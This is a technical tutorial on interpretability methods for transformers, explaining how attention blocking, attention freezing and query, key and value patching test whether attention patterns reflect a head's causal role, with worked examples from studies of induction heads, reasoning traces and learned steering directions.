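An attention pattern shows where a head reads, but researchers usually want to claim more than that. Suppose a text contains "Anna Petrov arrived early" and, some sentences later, reaches "Anna" again. A head at the second "Anna" attends to "Petrov". The obvious reading is that this is an induction head, which finds the earlier copy of the current word and uses the word after it to predict what comes next. For that to be right, the head has to affect the prediction, it has to do so by reading "Petrov", and it has to pick out "Petrov" because the word before it was "Anna". Researchers can test these claims in order:

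1. Replace the head's output at the second "Anna" and measure the change in the score of "Petrov". Do the same to other heads in the layer for comparison.
2. Stop the head from reading "Petrov" from that position. This is attention blocking, applied to a single cell of the attention table (an edge).
3. Replace only the key at "Petrov", and then only the value, with vectors from a text that differs in one word.

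If the first test has an effect and the second has none, the head matters because of something else it reads. If the first has no effect, the head may be irrelevant, or other heads may be compensating for its loss. In that case, it is worth blocking the same edge in every head with a similar pattern before rejecting the claim.

### What blocking an edge changes

To block an edge, researchers usually set its score to a very low number before the softmax. Its weight goes to zero, but the row must still sum to 1, so the other weights rise. Researchers can instead set the weight to zero after the softmax and leave the others unchanged. Suppose the attention weights from the second "Anna" are 0.5 on the start marker, an attention sink, 0.4 on "Petrov" and 0.1 on another surname, "Weiss".

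| Position | Normal | Blocked before the softmax | Zeroed after the softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| "Petrov" | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| "Weiss" | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

Blocking divides each remaining weight by 0.6, so the head now reads "Weiss" and the start marker more strongly than before. The measured effect includes that extra reading. Write $h$ for the head's normal output, $a$ for the blocked weight and $w = W_O v$ for what the head would write if it read only the blocked position. The two interventions change the output by

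$$\Delta_{\text{block}} = -\frac{a}{1-a}\,(w - h), \qquad \Delta_{\text{zero}} = -a\,w .$$

Suppose that a full unit of attention to "Petrov" adds 5 to the logit difference between "Petrov" and "Weiss", a unit on "Weiss" subtracts 5, and the start marker adds nothing. The head normally contributes 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Zeroing the edge lowers this by 2, to −0.5, while blocking lowers it by 2.33, to −0.83. If a unit on the start marker instead added 2, blocking would lower the contribution by only 1.67, because the extra attention to the start marker would offset part of the loss. Blocking can therefore overstate or understate what the edge contributed, depending on what the other positions in the row contribute.

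The distortion grows quickly with the weight of the blocked edge. Blocking an edge with a weight of 0.95 multiplies every other weight in the row by 20, so the weight on a full stop could rise from 0.01 to 0.2. This is awkward because researchers most want to test the heavy edges.

Zeroing avoids the redistribution but leaves a row that sums to 0.6, whereas the softmax always produces rows that sum to 1. That matters if the head's value vectors share a component, for instance from a learned bias. In a normal run the head writes that component in full wherever it attends, and later layers may depend on it. Blocking preserves the shared component, while zeroing removes 40% of it. Running both takes little compute, and a large disagreement between them suggests that the result depends on the redistribution or on the shared component. Blocking another position with a similar weight is also a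 useful control, because it disturbs the row about as much.

A null result is also hard to interpret, because the information may have another route. By the middle layers, positions after "Petrov" may already contain a copy of the name, so the second "Anna" can get it from them without attending to "Petrov". Blocking the edge from the second "Anna" to "Petrov" in all heads and layers doesn't close that route. The researcher would also have to stop the intermediate positions from attending to "Petrov", which disturbs much more of the model.

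### Replacing keys or values

The third test leaves the softmax alone and separates how the head finds "Petrov" from what it takes from there. It needs two variants of the text. One has "Maria Petrov" in the first sentence, and the other has "Anna Keller". If each name is a single token and the head works as claimed, replacing one vector at the position of "Petrov" should have these effects:

| Vector replaced | Source text | Attention to that position | Answer |
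|---|---|---|---|
| Key | "Maria Petrov" | Falls | "Petrov" loses support |
| Value | "Maria Petrov" | Unchanged | Little change |
| Key | "Anna Keller" | Little change | Little change |
| Value | "Anna Keller" | Unchanged | Support moves to "Keller" |

The last row is the most useful because the head still attends to the same position with the same weight, so a shift towards "Keller" can't come from redistributed attention.

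Replacing the key can also distinguish between mechanisms that produce identical attention patterns. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two. In the first, an earlier head records at "Petrov" that the previous word was "Anna", and the induction head matches this key against the current word. In the second, for which the paper reports evidence in GPT-2, an earlier head at the second "Anna" finds the position of the first "Anna". The induction head then uses that position, moved one place forward, as its query. Replacing the key with the one from "Maria Petrov" should break the first mechanism but not the second, because the position is the same in both texts. Replacing the query at the second "Anna" should break the second mechanism.

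In many recent models, several heads share one set of keys and values. Overwriting a shared key or value changes all of those heads at once, so to test a single head, the researcher has to intervene on that head's copy of the vector.

### Induction heads under ablation

Induction heads are the best-tested case of an attention reading. Olsson and colleagues define them by two scores, measured on repeated sequences of random tokens so that the head can't rely on grammar or meaning. The prefix matching score is the average attention from a token to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences. The copying score measures whether the head raises the logit of the token it attends to. The second score is necessary because, in their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads had high prefix matching scores but negative copying scores, meaning that they lower the logit of the token they attend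 to, as the negative name movers do.

To find out whether induction heads matter on ordinary text, Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from small transformers with one to six layers. Their outcome was the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, which measures how much the model gains from having more to read. They call this in-context learning. They used what they call a pattern-preserving ablation:

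1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with one head's output set to zero and all attention patterns held at their saved values.

With attention freezing, later heads lose whatever the removed head contributed to their values but still attend to the same positions. In a model without MLPs, where freezing leaves normalisation as the only non-linear step, the ablation subtracts every term that passes through the head.

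In the small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. Freezing the attention patterns probably had little effect on that result, because the induction heads were in the last layer and no later patterns depended on them. Freezing matters much more for previous-token heads, which in this circuit mainly supply the keys that induction heads match against. Freezing the patterns preserves that contribution even when a previous-token head is ablated, so a small effect is not evidence that the induction heads can work without that head.

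Olsson and colleagues found that removing most of the other heads increased in-context learning, the outcome measure. They suggest that damage to ordinary prediction leaves more tokens that the earlier text can help predict, so the gap between early and late tokens widens while the model as a whole gets worse. They regard the evidence for models with MLPs as only suggestive. An MLP may normally rely on two heads but work reasonably well with one, so removing either head alone would understate its importance. Removing a head may also break neurons by shifting their input, even if the head has no meaningful role. They didn't run the ablations on their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

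Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tested the pattern itself in a comment published with the paper. If a head's behaviour really amounts to "read the previous token", then forcing it to do exactly that should cost nothing. In two-layer models without MLPs, Scherlis replaced the heads' attention with idealised versions and measured

$$\text{recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{idealised}} - L_{\text{normal}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{normal}}},$$

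where $L$ is the model's loss. For example, if ablating a head raises the loss by 0.20 and idealising its pattern raises it by 0.07, the idealised pattern recovers 65%.

The previous-token pattern recovered 99%. Scherlis let the induction head attend only to the first token and to exact matches, which recovered about 65%. Allowing for matches on the two preceding tokens added 10%. Even with that addition, the usual description of an induction head missed about a quarter of what this head's attention did for the model, in a network this simple. The test is looser than causal scrubbing because it checks the pattern and leaves everything the head reads at its normal value, but it has the advantage of measuring how complete a reading is.

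### Choosing heads by pattern or by effect

The small-model results led many researchers to treat induction heads as the main mechanism by which language models learn from examples in a prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them with another candidate, function vector heads, in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function vector heads are supposed to carry a summary of the task that the examples illustrate, such as "give the opposite". Yin and Steinhardt chose induction heads by their attention scores on a random sequence of 50 tokens followed by its repeat, and function vector heads by patching. For each head, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the task was no longer clear, inserted the head's average output on intact prompts, and measured how much this raised the model's score for the right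 answer.

They took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. Two random groups of this size would overlap by only 2% on average, so finding no overlap is weak evidence that the groups are separate. The scores are correlated. In most models, the typical function vector head was at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

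This correlation affected the ablation results. Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of heads and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did, though less than removing function vector heads. They then repeated the test, but when removing induction heads they spared any head in the top 2% by function vector score, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing the remaining function vector heads still lowered it a lot.

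The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot tasks and then judged both groups on few-shot tasks. Using different tasks for the two steps reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Sparing the heads that belong to both groups also can't show which of their two properties matters for performance. But the finding about induction heads doesn't depend on how well the other group performed. Most heads that strongly attend to the token after an earlier copy of the current token could be removed without much loss on these tasks.

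Olsson and colleagues measured something else, so that doesn't make them wrong. When Yin and Steinhardt used the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In their smallest models, neither group mattered more than random heads. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier ablations, though those models and methods were quite different. Ordinary text often repeats names and phrases, so a head that copies them should help predict it, but may do little when the task is to give the opposite of a new word. A claim that a head "uses" what it reads therefore needs to specify the task, and the ablation has to measure performance on that task.

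### Stronger patterns, smaller effects

Training can also strengthen a pattern without making the model depend on it more. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, and others on the same kind of text mixed with short random sequences that immediately repeated. The repeats ran forwards in one version, backwards in another, and in both directions in a third. They removed the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer, or the same number of random heads, and measured the change in the average score on 19 few-shot tasks. The table gives the change from removing induction heads and then from removing random heads, as a percentage of the intact model's score.

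| Training text | 0.13B model | 0.5B model | 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| With forward repeats | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| With backward repeats | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| With both | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

In the two smaller sizes, models trained with repeats showed induction heads about two or three layers earlier than models trained on ordinary text. Yet removing the top induction heads hurt the models trained with repeats less. Sabry and Belz conclude that ordinary training produces induction heads the model relies on, while added repeats produce more redundant ones.

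Subtracting the loss from removing random heads reverses the order at 0.5B. The extra loss from removing induction heads is 14.1 points for the model trained on forward repeats and 10.4 for the model trained on ordinary text. At 1B, the ordinary model has the largest loss with or without this subtraction, but it also had the higher early peaks in induction score, so the attention pattern and the effect of removal agree. The clearest support for the paper's title comes from the smallest model, 0.13B, but its results also seem the noisiest, since removing random heads improved the score by 17% in one case.

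Sabry and Belz find that induction heads matter more than random heads in all 12 comparisons, which seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt. But Sabry and Belz intervened on all induction heads, including those that also score highly as function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt found the same thing when they didn't exclude those heads.

### Sentences in a reasoning trace

Attention readings become harder to check when the text is thousands of tokens long and the model wrote most of it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied a 14-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers. They used ten mathematics problems that the model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. They measured the importance of each sentence in three ways:

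- **Resampling.** They had the model continue from just before the sentence 100 times and from just after it 100 times. They kept only the continuations that replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning, and compared what followed.
- **Concentrated attention.** They averaged each head's weights over pairs of sentences and looked for heads that focus on a few sentences from far away, which they call receiver heads. A sentence scores highly if these heads attend to it from at least four sentences later.
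- **Suppression.** They blocked all attention to the sentence, in every head and layer, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later token changed.

Resampling needs no access to the model's internals and creates no unusual internal states, so it is a good standard for the other two. It measures a sentence's total influence, including what it does by way of later sentences. Suppression leaves the later sentences as they are and is closer to a direct effect. Bogdan and colleagues calculated the rank correlations within each solution and averaged them:

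| Measures compared | Mean correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Attention and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Suppression and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| The same, for sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

Attention and resampling correlated positively in 18 of the 20 solutions, and suppression and resampling in 19. This agreement is consistent but weak, although some disagreement is inevitable because the measures capture different things and resampling is noisy. A correlation of 0.2 is enough to show that receiver heads tend to attend to influential sentences, but too low to identify the influential sentences in a particular solution from attention alone.

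Receiver heads attended most to sentences that make a plan, express doubt or check earlier work, and least to calculations. Under resampling, plans and doubts also had a large influence on the answer and calculations a smaller one, but checks had little influence despite the attention they received.

The correlation between attention and suppression is weaker evidence than it looks. In the formula for blocking, the change in a head's output grows with the blocked weight, so blocking heavily attended sentences will tend to cause larger disturbances regardless of their content. Resampling isn't tied to the attention weights in this way, so its agreement with them is more informative.

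Bogdan and colleagues also ablated the receiver heads on 32 problems that the intact model solved 64.1% of the time. They chose the control heads from the same layers.

| Heads removed, of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. The effects of removing the two groups clearly differed only at 512 heads, over a quarter of the model's total. This suggests that heads with concentrated attention matter somewhat more than their neighbours. It doesn't test whether they matter because of the sentences they attend to, which would require blocking attention to those sentences in the receiver heads alone.

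Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge several confounds. Suppression makes the model process text in a way it never normally does. A sentence may also look unimportant because the model would have reached the same point by another route. Attention depends on position too. A late sentence shares attention with a larger number of earlier sentences, which lowers its score, but it is also closer on average to the sentences that attend to it, which raises its score. Exploratory checks gave the researchers no reason to think that position invalidated their findings, but they corrected for it only by leaving out nearby sentences. If influence under resampling also varies with position, position alone could explain some of the correlation. Comparing sentences at similar positions would be a simple way to check.

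### Mismatches in other transformers

Three studies from 2026 report larger disagreements between weights and effects, though none examines ordinary attention in a language model. In the most striking, *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to classify elliptic curves by rank. Elliptic curves are a family of cubic equations, and a curve's rank describes how plentiful its rational solutions are. The model's input is 128 numbers computed from the curve, $a_1$ to $a_{128}$, and it distinguishes rank 0 from rank 1 with about 99% accuracy. An extra position collects the information for the answer.

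Konda patched the residual stream from a rank 0 curve into a run on a rank 1 curve, one position at a time, and averaged the normalised effect over 200 pairs. The table compares some of the effects with one first-layer head's attention to each position.

| Input | Patching effect | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| $a_{31}$ | 0.034 | Below 0.01 |
| $a_{13}$ | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| $a_{19}$ | 0.022 | 0.029 |
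| $a_{7}$ | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| $a_{11}$ | Below 0.01 | 0.101 |

The input with the largest effect gets almost no attention, and the one with the most attention isn't among the ten with the largest effects. Konda concludes that attention is dissociated from causal importance. That is clearly true for this head, but any of the layer's three other heads might read $a_{31}$. The information could also reach the answer in two steps, through another position. Even the largest effect recovers only 3.4% of the gap between the two curves, so the exact ranking may not be very stable.

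The attention patterns were a poor guide to which particular inputs matter, but they did indicate the right kind of input. Across 50 separately trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads attended more to prime-numbered inputs than to the rest, and seven of the ten inputs with the largest effects are prime-numbered. This makes mathematical sense because the values at primes determine all the others.

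*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures how selective attention heads are, not what they select. TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer that predicts missing values in a table, and each layer has three heads that move information between columns. The measure is entropy, scaled so that 0 means all the attention goes to one place and 1 means it is spread evenly. On a task where the target was $ab + c$, two of the first layer's heads scored 0.22. Ablating one of them changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of ablating either of the other two heads in any layer. Ablating the other head that scored 0.22 changed almost nothing.

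This is good evidence against using selectivity as a measure of importance. It is weaker evidence against using attention patterns in general, because entropy discards where the weight goes, which is the most useful information in a pattern. The two heads may attend to different columns, and the unimportant one may even attend to a no-op sink, which a plot of contribution norms would reveal without any ablation.

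The third study concerns weights that look like attention but aren't attention between tokens. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) examines a 0.6-billion-parameter language model that replaces the plain sum in the residual stream with a softmax-weighted average. The model takes this average over the embedding and the outputs of earlier blocks of layers, before each attention layer or MLP. These routing weights show how much a layer draws on each earlier stage of the computation at the same position.

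Javadov removed one source at a time and rescaled the other attention weights to sum to 1, which is the same arithmetic as blocking an edge before the softmax. The task was to look up a value in a short list, with four possible answers. The table shows the average weight on each source and how much removing that source lowered the log probability of the right answer.

| Source | Weight, attention layers | Cost of removal | Weight, MLPs | Cost of removal |
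|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Latest finished block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

For the MLPs, the current block has more than twice the weight of the embedding, but removing it hurts performance only a fifth as much. Rescaling of the remaining weights is unlikely to explain this. By these averages, removing the current block multiplies the other weights by about 2.5, compared with only 1.3 for the embedding, yet removing the current block did less harm. Averaging over layers is a more serious concern. Nearly all of the embedding's effect came from the first third of the layers, and a single average for the whole model can't show whether the embedding's weight was concentrated there too.

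Javadov's control model gives a cleaner comparison. It was an ordinary language model, loaded into the same software with fixed routing weights that ignored the text. The weight on the current block averaged 0.84 for both attention layers and MLPs. Removing that block worsened performance by 2.64 in the attention layers and 8.82 in the MLPs, so the effect was more than three times as large in the MLPs at the same average weight.

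## Testing a patching result with attention patterns

A patching experiment measures how much the output changed, but not how the patch changed it. The attention patterns of later heads can help show how, and recording them takes no extra runs because the patched run already computes them. If a patch restores the mechanism the model normally uses, later heads should attend roughly as they do in the clean run.

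### Patterns in the corrupted and patched runs

The researcher records the attention patterns of the relevant later heads in the clean, corrupted and patched runs. Comparing the corrupted run with the clean one shows whether the corruption gave a working mechanism different information or disrupted the mechanism itself. Comparing the patched run with the clean one shows whether the patch repaired the mechanism.

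Zhang and Nanda did this for the name movers. On 500 clean IOI prompts, these heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the correct answer, and the name movers then gave "John" the weight that "Mary" had received. When they instead added Gaussian noise to the embedding of the second "John", the weights were 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

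Even without noise, the model might split its attention evenly between "John" and "Mary" if the second "John" were replaced with "Alice", because no name would then occur twice. An even split therefore doesn't prove that noise broke anything. Running the "Alice" prompt without noise would be a useful control.

The patched runs are better evidence. Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name, to their clean values. In runs corrupted by the swap, this brought the normalised logit difference to 1.04, where 1 is full recovery, and the name movers' attention returned almost to normal. In runs corrupted by noise, the same patch brought it to only 0.49, and the name movers' attention did not recover.

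The patterns also narrow down the cause. Both corruptions change only the second "John", and no position can read later ones, so the name movers' keys and values at the two names in the first clause are the same in every run. For a single head, the ratio of its weights on those names is

$$\frac{A_{\text{Mary}}}{A_{\text{John}}} = \exp\left(\frac{q \cdot (k_{\text{Mary}} - k_{\text{John}})}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

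which doesn't depend on any other position. If the ratio changes, the query at the final "to" must have changed. Restoring the S-inhibition heads repairs their contribution to that query, but other components contribute to it too. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise corrupts some of those contributions. Inserting the name movers' clean queries into the noisy run would test this.

Duplicate token head 0.10 is more puzzling, because restoring its clean output in the noisy run seemed to harm the model's performance. Under noise, its usual attention from the second "John" to the first largely disappears, probably because the head is in the first layer and reads the noisy embedding directly. That explains why the head stops working, but not why restoring its normal output makes the answer worse. The harm must come from how later components respond to that output in an otherwise noisy run, so the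 next step is to examine the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads and name movers after the patch.

Attention patterns can also reveal side effects. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) studies steering, which means shifting a model's activations to change its behaviour. Steering the queries often moved attention away from tokens the model needed for other tasks, and stronger steering did so more often. Adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged, so a shifted query alters attention only if it raises some scores more than others.

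### Freezing attention to split an effect

A changed pattern may or may not be responsible for the changed output. Attention freezing, which Olsson and colleagues used in their ablations, can separate the effect of where later heads read from the effect of what they copy:

1. Apply the patch, let everything later recompute, and measure the effect $e$.
2. Apply the patch again with all later attention patterns held at their values from the unpatched run. Call this effect $e_{\text{frozen}}$.
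3. Attribute $e_{\text{frozen}}$ to values and MLPs, and $e - e_{\text{frozen}}$ to changes in the attention weights.

The split is not perfectly clean. Again write $w_j = W_O v_j$, and use primes for the patched run. The head's output changes by

$$\sum_j A_j (w'_j - w_j) + \sum_j (A'_j - A_j)\, w_j + \sum_j (A'_j - A_j)(w'_j - w_j).$$

These sums are the change in values alone, the change in weights alone, and their interaction. Freezing attention keeps only the change in values, so $e - e_{\text{frozen}}$ includes the interaction. Suppose a patch raises a head's weight on a name from 0.1 to 0.6, and also changes the value there so that a weight of 1 would add 3 to the logit difference instead of 1. If the rest of the row adds nothing, the head's contribution rises from 0.1 to 1.8. With frozen attention it rises only to 0.3, so this method attributes 1.5 of the 1.7 increase to attention.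 Changing the weights while keeping the old values would add only 0.5 of that 1.5, and the other 1.0 comes from the interaction.

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) reports the opposite experiment, which inserts new attention patterns into a run and keeps that run's own values. It studies looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers several times. In a looped language model called Ouro, steering the internal state produced 251 correct answers out of 256 on a task where the unsteered model got none right. Copying only the attention patterns from the steered run into the unsteered run produced 248. Copying only the values produced none, as did copying patterns from an unrelated problem. In a smaller model, copying the steered patterns raised accuracy on a simpler task only from 39.2% to 61.6%.

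Researchers also freeze attention patterns so that heads can't shift attention away from a patched position. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, then asked how one of them feels about an invitation. Some heads attended mainly to the comma after a phrase such as "John hates parties,". The comma might have been an attention sink or might have held a summary of the phrase.

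They patched in value vectors from stories with the opposite feelings and kept the attention patterns frozen, because otherwise the model could have stopped attending to the patched commas. Patching the words before the commas lowered the logit difference by 38%, patching the commas alone lowered it by 37%, and patching both lowered it by 75%. So the commas carried about as much of the sentiment as the words did. Because attention was frozen, these results don't show what the model would do if its attention could respond to the patch.

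Some interventions hardly depend on changes in attention. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) finds that freezing attention in every layer reduces the performance of steering towards refusal by only 8.83%, so this steering works mainly through the values.

### When part of a state has more effect than the whole

Patching a direction learned by DAS often changes the output more than patching the whole activation, even though the whole activation should transfer everything the model computed there. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured how often this happens and used attention freezing to find out why. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B reads "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", and the patch comes from a negative review. They measured effects as fractions of the total effect $T$, the change in the logit difference when the whole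 prompt is replaced. Patching the whole residual stream at "cherished" in layer 10 had an effect of 0.09 $T$, compared with 0.86 $T$ for patching only the learned direction.

The comparison was repeated in six models with up to a billion parameters, on as many as 78 tasks each. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites, where a site is one part of the sentence at one layer.

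Patching part of a state can have a larger effect than patching all of it, if patching the rest pushes the output back. When the changes are small enough that the later computation is roughly linear, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. Suppose the source prompt changes the state by $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and the output responds to the state with gradient $g = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole state has an effect of $g \cdot \Delta = 1$, and patching along a unit direction $v$ has an effect of $(g \cdot v)(v \cdot \Delta)$. If $v$ is halfway between $g$ and $\Delta$, 22.5 degrees from each, its effect is 1.307 × 0.924 ≈ 1.207, and the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The patch along $v$ has a larger effect than the whole patch because it also moves the second coordinate, which is the same for both prompts.

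Training selects such directions when its objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, as the usual DAS loss does. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the whole-state effect at each site, most of the excess disappeared, but that alone shows little more than that the training worked. The difference between class averages is more informative because it involves no training on the output. Its effect also stayed close to the whole-state effect on the tasks where they could compare the two.

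#### How a learned direction changes attention

At "cherished", freezing attention reduced the learned direction's effect from 0.86 to 0.09 $T$. Over all the sites, it removed 58% of the summed excess but only 10% of the summed whole-state effect. Freezing only the final position's attention removed 43% of the excess, so most of the excess that runs through attention depends on where the final position attends.

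Tanyel and Ayvaz prove a proposition that explains how this can happen. Let $a$ be the gradient of a later head's attention score with respect to the state at the patched position. To first order, the whole patch changes the score by $a \cdot \Delta$, while the best single direction changes it by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(a \cdot \Delta + \lVert a \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert\right).$$

If the head doesn't read what changed between the prompts, $a \cdot \Delta$ is zero and patching the whole state doesn't change the head's attention. But a learned direction can combine the part of the state that changed with the part the head reads, so that patching along it uses the difference between the prompts to change what the head reads. This resembles the dormant pathway in Makelov and colleagues' small network, except that here the pathway runs through attention.

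The softmax can turn such a change into a large shift in attention. Suppose the head gives the position a weight of 0.01, and that $\lVert a \rVert = 4$, $\lVert \Delta \rVert = 3$ and $a \cdot \Delta = 0$. Patching along the learned direction can raise the score by 6, which multiplies the odds of attending there by about 400 and raises the weight to 0.80, whereas the whole patch leaves the weight at 0.01.

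The proposition covers only the first layer that reads the patched state, and it predicts poorly where the effect will run through attention. Simple measures, such as the size of the change in the state, predict this at least as well. In the film review, no head in that first layer raised its attention to "cherished" by more than 0.02, and the large rise came in a later layer. The averages also hide a difference between the two patching directions. In one training run, nearly all the effect came from patching negative reviews into positive ones. The same patch in the other direction lowered this attention and had an effect of only 0.03 $T$.

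#### A check for learned directions

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting a learned effect in three steps:

1. Patch the whole state at the same site. Also measure how much this site adds when one other part of the sentence is patched in the same layer, and use whichever setting gives the larger effect on the training prompts.
2. Divide the learned effect by this whole-state effect. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and don't treat it as stronger evidence about the site.
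3. If the whole state has no reliable positive effect but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the model uses the site.

In each case, they also repeat the learned patch with frozen attention. The table gives some of their results as multiples of $T$. The last row comes from a different template.

| Site | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
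| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Final state before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | About 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| "very", layer 12 | About 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

Freezing removes nothing at the final state because no attention layers follow it. It also removes little at "very", where the whole state has no reliable effect. So an effect can survive freezing even if the model doesn't normally produce it there.

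A large drop under freezing does not mean that an effect is artificial. The S-inhibition heads work by redirecting the name movers, so freezing the name movers' attention should remove most of a genuine effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz's evidence is the contrast between the two patches, since freezing removed much of the learned excess but little of the whole-state effect. Freezing is also an intervention. It combines patched values with attention weights computed from a different state, which the model would not do by itself, and later layers may react to the mismatch.

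Comparing a direction with the whole state can also mislead, because the whole activation may contain a second signal that opposes the one under study. Patching a direction that isolates the right signal would then have a larger effect than patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the final state with sentences where the subject's number determines the verb. In the original prompts, the noun changed along with its number ("senators" to "minister"). When only the number changed, the direction's effect still exceeded the whole activation's by about the same amount, so the change of noun did not cause the difference. An opposing signal tied to the plural form remains possible.

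A ratio above 1 also doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. Patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful also had a larger effect than patching the whole stream. Tigges and colleagues reported a score of 109.8% for a learned sentiment direction at a site where patching the whole state scores exactly 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran that experiment, they got 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the published excess may be due to chance.

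### Replacing queries, keys and values separately

Freezing shows whether changed attention matters but not what changed it. Replacing queries, keys and values one at a time gives more detail, especially if each replacement should produce a different output. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text. Each image was a row of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape. The model had to answer questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?"

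Suppose the question is about the star in the run that receives the patch and about the heart in the source run, whose image has the shapes in a different order. If a head's queries carry the request, replacing them should make the model read the letter in the heart in its own image. If its keys carry the layout, replacing them should make the model read the panel where the source image has its star. Replacing both should make it read the panel where the source image has its heart. Gandikota and colleagues chose the letters so that each outcome gave a different answer.

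They patched heads at the word that names the shape, and tested them on 500 pairs of runs they hadn't used to select the heads. They also recorded the attention of 100 heads that, according to earlier work, attend to the part of an image being described. They didn't patch those 100 heads in these tests, so the attention of those heads is a second measure of whether the patch worked.

| Replaced | Expected answer | Attention on the expected panel |
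|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | 81.0% | 73.3% |
| Image keys of 8 heads | 83.1% | 82.3% |
| Queries and keys of 10 heads | 95.0% | 93.0% |

The two measures agree closely, which suggests the patches changed the answer by redirecting attention to another panel. Patching random heads from the same layers almost never produced the expected answers.

Replacing image values at the same word left the answer unchanged in 95.4% of cases. The heads at that word determine which panel to read but don't retrieve the letter, so the values they read from that panel hardly differ between the images. At the final token, a mostly different set of 32 heads retrieves the letter. Replacing their queries moved the answer to the source's panel in 74.0% of cases, and replacing their image values produced the source's letter in 93.7%. A null result from a value patch therefore applies only to the heads and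 position tested.

To patch a head's values, Gandikota and colleagues kept its attention weights $A_j$ fixed and added $\sum_j A_j (v'_j - v_j)$ to its output before multiplying by the output matrix. This is the values-only term from the freezing calculation, applied to one head. To patch a head's keys, they recomputed only that head's scores, because four heads in this model share each set of keys.

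Even then, a query may carry more than one kind of information. In 8.1% of cases, the query patch sent the model to the panel selected in the source run rather than to the requested shape. The model computes the panel over several layers at the same word, so the queries of later heads already contain part of the result. Gandikota and colleagues then ranked heads by how much their queries transferred the request without the panel. They needed 128 heads, but the patch transferred the request in 94.5% of cases and the panel in none.

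To find which earlier component changed a query, researchers can use the version of path patching that Wang and colleagues applied to the IOI circuit. They replaced one earlier head's output, held all other heads' outputs at their normal values, and recorded the query that a later head then computed. In a final run, they inserted only that query and recomputed everything after it. The same procedure works for keys and values.

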